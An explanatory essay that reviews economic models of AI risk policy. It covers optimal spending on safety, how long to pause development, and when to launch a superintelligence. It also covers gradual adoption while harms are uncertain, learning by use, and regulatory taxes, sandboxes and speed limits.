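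The 15.8% is too high by the paper's own valuation of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. That would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation gives too high a share because it compares one year's loss of consumption with the effect of ten years of spending. If the loss counts in all ten years, the best spending at a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. A share of 15.8% would be right for a risk of 10%. The simulations use the same equation, so their results are also too high.

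In slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) makes the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP, is easy to justify. With about 340 million Americans, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Under the paper's baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, so it would have to be two and a half times as effective as assumed. That is possible if the first safety projects are much more productive than later ones, but nobody has measured whether they are.

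Jones's model does not compare spending on safety with slowing down. Spending does not delay the benefits of AI, but it may be a poor substitute for time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan assumes that a laboratory which raises safety research from 5% to 100% of its computing power learns only 2.7 times as fast. If returns diminish that quickly, money alone may not make AI safe by a fixed date. In the slides, Jones also asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety. Such a tax could fund safety work and also slow development somewhat by making chips more expensive.

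### How long a pause should last

Gan's model shows what a month's pause is worth. The hazard combines state and transition risk, and safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. During a pause transition risk stops, but people remain exposed to the models that already exist. The value of a month is approximately

m × A − w

where m is the share of later risk that a month of safety research removes, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

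Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humanity loses control. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.117. By month 16, w has risen and A has shrunk enough that a pause would increase the hazard.

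If the laboratory pauses for the first twelve months and moves its research computing power to safety, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. A later pause can be better if stronger models help safety researchers and early findings go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause begins in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

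Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the forecasters' guess that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%, so these figures are not evidence that such research works. The 15% figure also depends on the laboratory resuming at its old pace, although its computing power has quadrupled during the pause. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and the laboratory afterwards uses its usual share of the larger supply for research, the remaining risk is 20%. Bostrom lists this build-up of computing power among the ways a pause could backfire. Another is pausing so early that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again.

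Gan leaves out people who die of other causes during the delay. Bostrom makes these deaths the main cost of waiting. In his model of when to launch a superintelligence, the average person has a 2.5% yearly risk of death before launch and about 0.07% after a successful one. Safety work steadily lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when this risk has fallen to

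p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀ + ρ)

where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates before and after launch, k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and ρ is the discount rate. Higher mortality before launch raises the acceptable risk and shortens the wait. Discounting lengthens it, because most of the extra years of life lie far in the future. The table gives Bostrom's results for two starting risks.

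| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait from 20% risk, no discounting | Wait from 50% risk, no discounting | Wait from 20% risk, 3% discounting | Wait from 50% risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

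The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow but still useful. Waiting is often pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. The waits become shorter if life after launch is also twice as good as life today.

Bostrom then supposes that safety work speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for another year, at 5% for five more years and at 2% after that. With a 3% discount rate, the best pause before launch is about four months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends when safety progress slows.

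In such scenarios it can be best to develop the system faster and then pause, a strategy that Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year during development that would normally take five years, the best plan is to finish the system immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years before launching it. The model therefore supports a pause before launch but not a general slowdown of research. It assumes that developers can keep the finished system safely contained during the pause. If having the system were dangerous even before launch, Gan's cost of standing still would apply.

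Medical progress would justify a longer pause because fewer people would die during it. If mortality before launch fell to the level Bostrom expects afterward, the best pause in the 50% case would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's timing model also leaves out future generations. Haggstrom finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who could live in the future, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this calculation first. In an online reply to critics, Bostrom said he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter as a complete account of ethics, but thought it could be one component of a more plausible view.

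The best length for a pause depends heavily on its aim. If the aim is only to keep humanity alive, ordinary deaths during the delay don't count against it, but the risk of extinction from other causes does. Bostrom describes a model by Binder (2021) in which the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the risk of extinction from launching AI starts at 20%, and safety work lowers that launch risk by 10% a year. The best delay is then 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's undiscounted model, and the launch risk would have fallen to 0.9%. If the background risk is 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years. Both delays assume that safety work stays equally productive throughout, which Bostrom doubts.

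*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger ones. Safety research may therefore not reduce the total risk if a new technique leads a selfish developer to launch earlier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, argue that even people who care only about long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress, because stagnation is dangerous in their main model. Their argument depends on safety improving with general technological progress, whereas the 29-year delay depends on safety improving through research that can continue while AI development is paused.

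The value of reducing AI risk also depends on whether the risk stays low afterwards. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century, because the same danger would return in the next. A delay that makes AI safer has much more long-term value if the risk then stays low, as it does after the peak in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

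## When is it best to adopt AI slowly and wait for evidence?

Nobody knows whether some of the feared harms of AI will ever appear, and some of the evidence comes only with time. Jones and most of the economists who followed him nevertheless assume that the planner knows how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024) instead ask how quickly a society should adopt a new technology when its dangers are uncertain. Their model concerns the use of AI across the economy and measures harm in lost output.

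### A technology that may turn out to be harmful

The economy has many sectors, such as banking, schools and retail. Each can use an old technology, which produces Qₒ a year, or a new one, which produces αQₙ, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The old technology improves at a yearly rate gₒ, and the new one improves at a faster rate gₙ.

The new technology may have harmful uses that will one day become apparent, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Sectors that can go back to the old technology then do so at once and suffer no damage. But a sector that was using the new technology has a probability η of being stuck with it for ever, in which case it causes damage of δQₙ a year. (Here δ stands for damage,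 not the risk of extinction.) The damage could come from disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks.

People learn by waiting, because a disaster that was coming might have struck already, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming at all. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the odds μ/(1 − μ) shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) over t years without a disaster. If μ starts at 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. With λ at 0.05, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average, and thirty years without one reduce the odds to about 1 to 18 and μ to about 5%.

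### When a sector should switch

The planner is risk-neutral and wants a sector to use the new technology if

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output that the sector gains this year. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the output the sector could have produced with the old technology plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − gₒ and ρ − gₙ turns these growing yearly losses into present values.

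Take a sector in year 30 with α = 1, η = 0.5, a discount rate of 4%, and growth of 2% with the old technology and 2.6% with the new. If the technologies were equally good at the start, the new one now produces 19.7% more. The chance of getting stuck this year is about 0.13%. If the damage is twice the sector's output, getting stuck would lose about 136 times the old technology's annual output. The expected loss is then 17.9% of that annual output, which is less than the 19.7% gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage is three times output, the expected loss rises to 29% and the sector should wait.

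When sectors differ only in their damage, the condition reduces to a threshold. A sector should use the new technology if δ is below

L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − gₒ)]

where R = Qₒ/Qₙ is the old technology's quality relative to the new one's. The threshold rises as the belief in a disaster falls and as the new technology pulls ahead, so sectors that could do little harm adopt first.

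These formulas depend only on the planner's current belief. A sector can switch back at any time before a disaster, so adopting today removes no later options unless the disaster strikes while the sector is using the technology. The planner waits because this year's danger is still too high, and would make the same choice at the same belief even without expecting to learn more. In the example of release, delay and ban, by contrast, a year's delay was worthless unless the planner learned something.

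### Forty to sixty years

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with the numbers used above. The discount rate matches a 4% interest rate, and 2% growth is typical of rich economies. For the new technology, they try growth rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, based on a consultancy's forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. The 20% chance of a disaster is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. They assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck and that damage ranges evenly from one to five times a sector's output.

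The table applies the formula for L to these numbers.

| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

No sector should adopt before year 18 in the slower case or year 9 in the faster one. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% and almost 60 at 3.8%. When sectors differ in their damage, as they do here, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, because each halving of a small belief roughly doubles the damage that the planner will risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in their *Online Appendix* that when sectors differ in their benefits instead, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

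The early delay arises partly because the technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. The potential damage is also large. If every sector had adopted while the technologies were still equal, a disaster would leave half of them stuck with damage averaging three times their output. For every 100 units of output before the disaster, the economy would afterwards produce 100 and suffer damage of 150, which is worse than losing all output. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the range of damages for illustration and did not estimate it.

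The rate λ sets both how soon a disaster would come and how quickly people learn. If a disaster took 40 years to arrive on average instead of 20, adoption at 2.6% growth would begin sooner, in year 15, because each year would be less dangerous. But it would finish later, in year 51, because people would learn less from each year without a disaster.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

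The planner adopts a faster-growing technology in more sectors than a slower-growing one during the first two decades, but in fewer sectors after year 22. A higher growth rate, gₙ, makes the damage from a stuck sector grow faster, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. It also places more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of them.

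Both effects come from the term ρ − gₙ. Damage that starts at one unit a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or 71 units, at 2.6% growth and 1/0.002, or 500 units, at 3.8% growth. The benefit of using the technology for one more year rises far less.

The effect reverses for sectors that could do only small damage. The next table gives the year the planner would let a sector adopt AI.

| Damage if stuck, relative to output | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
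|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | year 9 | year 2 |
| 1 | year 18 | year 9 |
| 2 | year 29 | year 37 |
| 3 | year 35 | year 48 |
| 5 | year 43 | year 59 |

If a sector is stuck with a new technology and loses half its output to damage, it is still better off than with the old technology once the new one is twice as good. That takes 116 years if the new technology has a growth advantage of 0.6 percentage points, but only 39 years if the advantage is 1.8 points, so faster growth shortens the period in which being stuck is a loss. But if people do not know how large the damage will be, any chance of large damage justifies a longer wait, even when the expected damage is small.

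Adoption is also delayed if AI adds very little to growth. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), Acemoglu expected AI to raise GDP by only 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, or little more than 0.1 percentage points a year. At 0.1 points, adoption should begin in year 40 and finish in year 65, because so small a benefit doesn't justify the risk until the believed probability of a disaster is close to zero. In this calibration, AI should therefore be adopted more slowly when its growth benefit is very small or very large than when it is in between.

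### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm makes the same calculation as the planner but counts only the damage it bears itself, γ, instead of the full damage, δ. It therefore adopts as soon as L exceeds γ. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set γ to the square root of δ, so a sector that causes damage worth four times its output bears only twice its output. After 30 quiet years, firms would have adopted in 92% of sectors at 2.6% growth and in 37% at 3.8% growth, while the planner would want adoption in 29% and 14% of sectors, respectively.

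The difference between the planner's path and the firms' path is large enough to make a crude rule worthwhile. In year 30 of the slower case, adoption is worth 1.6% of the new technology's potential output on the planner's path and −5.8% on the firms' path, net of the expected loss from a disaster. A complete ban would yield zero, and the firms' path is worth less than that in every year from the first adoption until year 35, so a ban that ended in year 35 would raise welfare compared with no rule. It would, however, forgo the early gains from the least harmful sectors. This result depends on the square-root assumption, and nobody has measured what share of AI's damage firms would bear.

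Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Such a sector has a high δ and a low γ, so it adopts early when it should adopt late. Counting the sectors that use AI would not reveal this problem, because the total could be right even if the wrong sectors had adopted it.

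Real firms may be more patient than those in the model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that a firm can gain by postponing full deployment when it expects much better AI soon, especially if the system it installs today would be hard to upgrade. In that case, faster progress slows adoption even without regulation. But because the firm is waiting for a better product, it won't necessarily wait longest where AI would do the most damage to others.

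### Taxes and sandboxes

The planner can correct each firm's choice with a tax on using the new technology before a disaster:

τ = μλη × (δ − γ)/(ρ − gₙ) × Qₙ

The tax equals the expected damage to others from one more year of use. It is highest in sectors where adoption is hard to reverse and most of the damage falls on other people. Each year without a disaster lowers the tax by making people think one is less likely, while improvements in the technology raise the tax by increasing the potential damage. The tax eventually disappears only if λ is greater than gₙ, meaning that people learn faster than the potential damage grows.

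Suppose AI at a bank would cause damage worth twice the bank's output, and the bank would bear all of it. AI at a social media platform would cause damage worth four times the platform's output, and the platform would bear a quarter of it. At 2.6% growth, the bank should adopt AI in year 29 and the platform in year 40, but without regulation the platform would adopt it in year 18. The right tax on the bank is zero. The tax on the platform should be 49% of its output in year 18 and fall to 18% by year 40, when the platform adopts AI.

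A single tax for all sectors cannot achieve this. At any tax rate, the platform adopts before the bank because the platform expects to bear less damage. A tax high enough to delay the platform's adoption until year 40 would delay the bank's even longer.

A single tax works perfectly if the sectors that do more damage to society also bear more of it themselves. This holds in the square-root illustration, where a uniform tax of about 6.5% of output in year 30 would hold adoption at 29% instead of 92%. The tax has to rise from 1% of output in year 20 to 12% in year 40, even as a disaster comes to seem less likely, because the sectors close to adopting in later years leave more of their damage to others.

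When firms would adopt in the wrong order, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a *sector sandbox*. Sectors with damage below a chosen level may use the technology immediately, and the rest must wait until a set date. In the example, the regulator could let the bank adopt immediately and bar the platform until year 40, and both would then adopt at the right time. With many sectors, a sandbox is less precise because all the barred sectors are allowed to adopt on the same date.

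Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. Without regulation, the first of the barred sectors to adopt would do so too early, so delaying it slightly must raise welfare. The proof does not cover badly chosen sandboxes. If a ban lasts too long, the lost output exceeds the expected damage it prevents.

Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax is better still, because the sandbox corrects the order in which sectors adopt AI and the tax delays adoption in the sectors left unrestricted. The regulator must know roughly where AI could do the most harm, but needs less detail than it would to set a separate tax for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this with the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. They add that such rules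 should change as AI improves and people learn more about its risks.

### Which assumptions matter

The discount rate in the model must exceed the new technology's growth rate, because otherwise the future would have infinite value. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the planner stops adopting the technology almost entirely. By year 30, the planner would have adopted it in 14% of sectors at 3.8% growth, 7.5% at 3.9% and under 1% at 3.99%. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that the benefits are then nearly infinite even with a short delay, so avoiding a disaster takes priority.

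But this also means that the results depend on the very distant future. At 3.8% growth, half of the present value of a stuck sector's damage comes more than 340 years after the disaster. People seem unlikely to take centuries to replace a harmful technology. If they could free the stuck sectors after 50 years, full adoption would come in year 25 at 3.8% growth and in year 34 at 2.6%. A discount rate of 6% has a similar effect, with full adoption in year 24 at the higher growth rate and year 31 at the lower. Under either change, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth speeds adoption up instead of slowing it, at least at these growth rates.

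The assumption that damage grows with capability is just as important. In the Online Appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the exercise with damage fixed at one to five times a sector's initial output. Adoption is then much quicker, and faster growth always speeds it up. Their condition implies full adoption in about year 21 at 2.6% growth and year 10 at 3.8%. They argue that many feared harms do grow with capability, such as disinformation, which is more persuasive when a better language model writes it. Other harms might not, since a leak of personal records, for example, does the same damage however capable the system that leaked them.

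The model needs a limit on damage before it can include risk aversion. After a disaster, the damage from stuck sectors grows at the new technology's rate, while the rest of the economy goes back to growing at the old one. If a disaster struck in year 30 on the planner's path at 2.6% growth, the damage would exceed the economy's total output after about 350 years. A risk-neutral planner gives that little weight, but a planner with a risk aversion of 1 or more would regard zero consumption as infinitely bad, and so would never adopt in any of these sectors. With a limit on damage, risk aversion would probably still make the planner more cautious, as it does in Jones's models.

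The last major assumption is that people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. If people learned nothing from quiet years and the belief stayed at 20%, adoption at 2.6% growth would begin in year 37 and never pass 70% of sectors. At 3.8% growth, it would never pass 10% of sectors. The assumption matters for AI because the technology keeps changing. Ten quiet years with today's systems may reveal little about the dangers of much more capable ones, but in the model they count as evidence about every later version.

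Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that early adoption becomes more attractive if people learn about AI's harms by using it. A Marginal Revolution post about Acemoglu and Lensman's paper makes the same point. It adds that rival countries may be less careful, and that a regulator might push development into forms that are harder to monitor.

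The planner could also have reason to wait if the technology might become safer over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how to model this by letting a harmful technology become harmless at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is more widely used. Acemoglu and Lensman leave out such improvements. They note that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

### How fast AI has actually spread

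2026 is about year four if we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the main calibration, no sector should be using AI yet. In another example in the Online Appendix, where damage ranges from zero to five times output, the planner would by now have adopted AI in about 6% of sectors at 2.6% growth and 14% at 3.8% growth.

Actual use is higher by every measure. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any part of their work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The share is higher among large firms, averaging 40.7% over six surveys for those with at least 250 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025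 accounted for 32% of employment.

Other measures give higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes payment data in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026.

None of this proves that AI has spread too fast, because a firm can use AI without switching its production to it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm that is trying a chatbot and could easily stop does not face the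 risk that the model describes. The risk grows when firms reorganise their work around AI and lose the staff or systems they would need to go back.

The order of adoption may be a greater concern. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI in early May, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. In Kent Applied's figures, AI use in health care and social assistance stayed above the national average throughout the year. If failures or misuse would do more harm in finance and health care than in retail, the planner would have wanted retail to adopt AI first. Nobody has measured δ for these sectors, and their benefits also differ, so finance may gain enough from AI to justify adopting early despite the larger risk.

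## What if harms can be discovered only by using the technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning by waiting, meaning that the harms of AI become known over time however few people use it. Gans doubts that this is true of many of the harms people fear. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a drug is toxic, because it will act in much the same way on later patients. It is much harder to test how millions of people will change their behaviour. Generative AI may discourage students by making their work difficult to assess, yet over several years it may also give them new ways to learn. A social media algorithm can look harmless in a short trial but still change how people behave once everyone uses it. If such effects appear only with wide use, society learns nothing about them during a pause and discovers them later if adoption starts slowly.

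### How use speeds up discovery

Gans's model has two periods, which can be read as years. In each, a planner chooses what share of potential users have the AI. Full use brings a yearly benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, a yearly damage d that is larger than b. The planner starts with a belief μ, the probability that the AI is harmful. If it is, the chance that anyone notices in the first year equals x, the share of people using it that year. A harmless AI never raises an alarm, so one alarm settles the matter. After a year without one, the belief falls to

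μ₂ = μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

If μ starts at 20% and half of all users have the AI, a quiet year lowers μ to 11%. A quiet year lowers it to zero if everyone has the AI and leaves it at 20% if no one does.

Suppose the planner can withdraw the AI after a year. Giving it to everyone immediately is worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β is today's value of one unit next year. The first two terms are the average result of the first year, and the last is the benefit of continuing if the AI proves safe. The total is positive if

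μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

With b = 100, d = 800 and a 5% discount rate, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt the AI only if μ were below 12.5%. Learning by doing raises the limit to 21.8%. At a belief of 20%, the expected loss in the first year is 60 and the discounted expected gain in the second is 76, so immediate release is worth 16. If the benefits continued for ever instead of for one more year, the limit would be 75%, because the knowledge gained by risking one bad year would be useful in every later year.

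A cautious partial release is the worst choice here. If the planner starts with a 20% belief that the AI is harmful and releases it to 30% of users, a year without harm lowers that belief only to 15%. This is still above the 12.5% threshold for withdrawing the AI, so the planner has lost 18 without learning enough to change the decision. From the same starting belief, releasing the AI to fewer than 78% of users is worse than not releasing it, so Gans's planner gives it to everyone or to no one.

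### When people cannot go back

Now suppose that everyone who adopts the AI in the first year is stuck with it in the second. Wide use still reveals the harm, but it also leaves fewer people to protect from it. If the planner intends to extend the AI to everyone after a quiet year, the total payoff is

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of learning. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and zero when x is 1, because nobody can use what they learn. It is largest when half of all users have the AI. As long as the total is positive, the best share is

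x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2βμ(d − b)]

or everyone, if the formula gives more than 1. (Gans's manuscript of January 2024 has slips in the algebra for both cases. The formulas here follow from its payoffs.)

The table shows how many people should get the AI in the first year, using the numbers above. For learning by waiting, it assumes that one year reveals the truth.

| Chance of harm | Reversible, learning by waiting | Reversible, learning by doing | Irreversible, learning by waiting | Irreversible, learning by doing |
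|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | No one | 65% |
| 14% | No one | Everyone | No one | 44% |
| 20% | No one | Everyone | No one | No one |
| 25% | No one | No one | No one | No one |

In every row, learning by doing favours at least as much early use as learning by waiting. Reversibility strengthens the case for early use, most clearly at 20%, where the planner releases a reversible AI to everyone and an irreversible one to no one. When adoption is irreversible, learning by doing can lower or raise early use compared with learning nothing. At 10%, a planner who expected to learn nothing would release the AI to everyone, because it does more good than harm on average, but the prospect of learning leads the planner to withhold it from 35% of users. At 14%, the planner releases the AI to 44% of users when it would otherwise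 have released it to none.

### When the case for speed fails

Gans's argument for early adoption works only if there is a second period in which people can act on what they have learned. There is no such period if an AI kills everyone, or if a harm takes so long to appear that the damage is done before anyone notices. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, accepts that learning from real use is of limited help when nobody can undo the rollout, and recommends looking for more reliable laboratory tests in that case.

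Protection against harm can also weaken the case for adopting AI early to learn about it. Gans mentions spending on cybersecurity, education and tools against misinformation. Suppose such measures halved the damage from 800 to 400. At a belief of 20%, the value of the information from full first-year use would fall from 76 to 57, because the AI would now be worth using in the second year even without that information.

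Information about harm is also less useful if people have nothing to switch to. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans considers two competing technologies, each of which reveals its harms only through use. If everyone uses the first for a year and no harm appears, people know that it is safe but have learned nothing about the second. Research on the second would provide an alternative in case the first proved harmful. But research on the first can also make it good enough to keep despite its harm. If each advance adds 100 in benefits and the harm is 150, people should abandon a harmful technology after one advance but keep it after two. Dividing research more evenly between the technologies is therefore not always the best protection against harm.

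Finally, Gans's planner acts for the whole world, but real governments can learn from countries that adopt AI before they do. Each government therefore has a reason to wait, and together they may discover harms too slowly.

### Trying the AI on a few users

Gans assumes that a trial with 5% of users would reveal a real harm only 5% of the time. Small trials are much more useful if a few users are enough to reveal it. The system in the earlier example had a one-time benefit of 100 and a 20% chance of a one-time harm of 800. Waiting a year was worth 76 when we could learn whether the system was harmful just by waiting, but it is worth nothing if we can learn this only by using the system.

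Suppose instead that the planner gives the system to 5% of users now and that this always exposes a real harm within a year. The trial loses 3 on average, a twentieth of the 60 that releasing it to everyone would lose. If the system proves safe, which has an 80% chance, releasing it to the other 95% is worth 95, or 90.5 after a year's discounting. The plan is worth 0.8 × 90.5 − 3, or about 69. That is only about 7 less than if the planner could learn whether the system is safe without a trial.

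The plan's value depends on how well the trial detects harm. If the trial catches a harmful system 80% of the time, the plan is worth 44, and at 50% it is worth 6. Below about 45%, the planner does better by shelving the system without a trial. The detection rate matters more than the 3 lost in the trial, so a regulator has good reason to pay for careful monitoring of the first users.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. That advice fits this example better than it fits his own model, where small trials reveal too little to be worthwhile. Whether small trials reveal enough probably depends on the harm. A few thousand users may be enough to show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they could not show what happens to public debate when most people get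 their news from AI. Guerreiro and colleagues make such trials, which they call beta tests, a formal stage of regulation.

### A developer who knows more and cares less

So far the planner has seen all the evidence and made all the decisions, but in practice the developer often sees the results first and has different interests. In the example, the developer collects the whole benefit of 100 and bears 200 of the 800 in harm. If the system is harmful, the developer has a net loss of 100 and society a net loss of 700. If the only choice is to release the system or shelve it, the developer releases it whenever the chance of harm seems below 50%. Release benefits society on average only if that chance is below 12.5%.

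Society can then be worse off when the developer has a little private knowledge of the risk than when it has none. Suppose the chance of harm is 60% and a small trial is impossible. The developer expects to lose 20 from a release, so it shelves the system and society gets zero. Now suppose the developer has a private test that catches 40% of harmful systems and never flags a safe one. If the system passes, the chance of harm falls to 47% and the developer releases it. Society's expected payoff drops from zero to 0.4 × 100 − 0.36 × 700 = −212.

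Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this *weak optimism*. The evidence reassures the firm enough to continue, but would not reassure a regulator who saw it. They prove that the worst way for an unregulated firm to learn is through bad news that may arrive at any scale, where each step without bad news makes the firm just confident enough to take the next. This is a plausible pattern for rare disasters such as pandemics or financial crashes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, that process can end in large losses if nobody limits the firm.

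Small differences in risk aversion between a firm and society are enough to make the expected loss unlimited. In one example, consumption rises with the scale of the technology, l, as e^l if the technology is beneficial and falls as e^(−l) if it is harmful. A firm with a risk aversion of 1.4 will continue if the odds of harm are below about e^(−0.8l), while the loss to a society with a risk aversion of 2 grows as e^l. Multiplying these odds by the loss gives e^(0.2l), so the expected loss grows without limit as the possible scale increases. With a risk aversion of 1.6, the firm would continue only if the odds were below e^(−1.2l), and the expected loss would stay finite.

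A tax proportional to scale can correct the firm's choice at the regulator's initial belief, but it may be too low to stop a firm that has become slightly more optimistic. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore recommend a hard limit, with no tax on activity below it.

### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

*Technology Speed Limits* adds the passage of time. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and in each period a firm may increase the technology's scale but never reduce it. Evidence can come from both the technology's use and the passage of time. Some side effects appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough, and new evidence can change the interpretation of earlier small-scale results. The firm sees all the evidence the regulator sees, and perhaps more. The firm also gives losses less weight relative to gains than society does, though the regulator doesn't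 know how much less.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge a policy by its *worst-case guarantee*, which is society's expected payoff under that policy if the firm's private knowledge and preferences are the least favourable possible. The best policy is the one with the highest guarantee. The regulator still uses its own estimate of how dangerous the technology is, so it assumes the worst only about the firm.

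The 5% trial can illustrate the proof's two steps. Suppose the regulator sees the results, and the best plan it could carry out by itself is to run the trial and then allow a full release if no harm appears. Suppose this plan is worth 69.

The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than the regulator's own best plan, so no policy can guarantee more than 69.

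A speed limit reaches this figure. The regulator caps use at 5% in the first year and lifts the cap in the second if the trial finds no harm. A firm without private knowledge goes up to the cap each year, which gives society 69. A better-informed firm might stay below the cap. Because it pays no tax below the cap and cares less about harm than society does, it would hold back only when society would also want it to. For example, a firm that knew from the start whether its system was harmful would never release a harmful one, and society would get 76. Private knowledge can therefore raise society's payoff under this policy but cannot lower it.

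The cap has to change over time for this to work. With an uninformed firm, a permanent cap of 5% would be worth −3, since society would bear the losses from the trial and never use the result. Setting no cap in the first year would be worth −60. If the harm took two years to appear among the first users, the cap should stay at 5% for two years, and the plan would be worth 66.

### Why the regulator would keep the promise

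A restriction works poorly if firms expect the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy would do at least as well with every possible firm and better with some. A speed limit meets this condition. When a firm stops below the cap, the regulator has no reason to push it further, because the firm's caution probably signals bad news. When a firm reaches the cap and asks for more, the regulator cannot tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or is only weakly optimistic, so the reason for the cap still holds. The cap changes as the regulator receives new evidence of its own, but by a rule set in advance.

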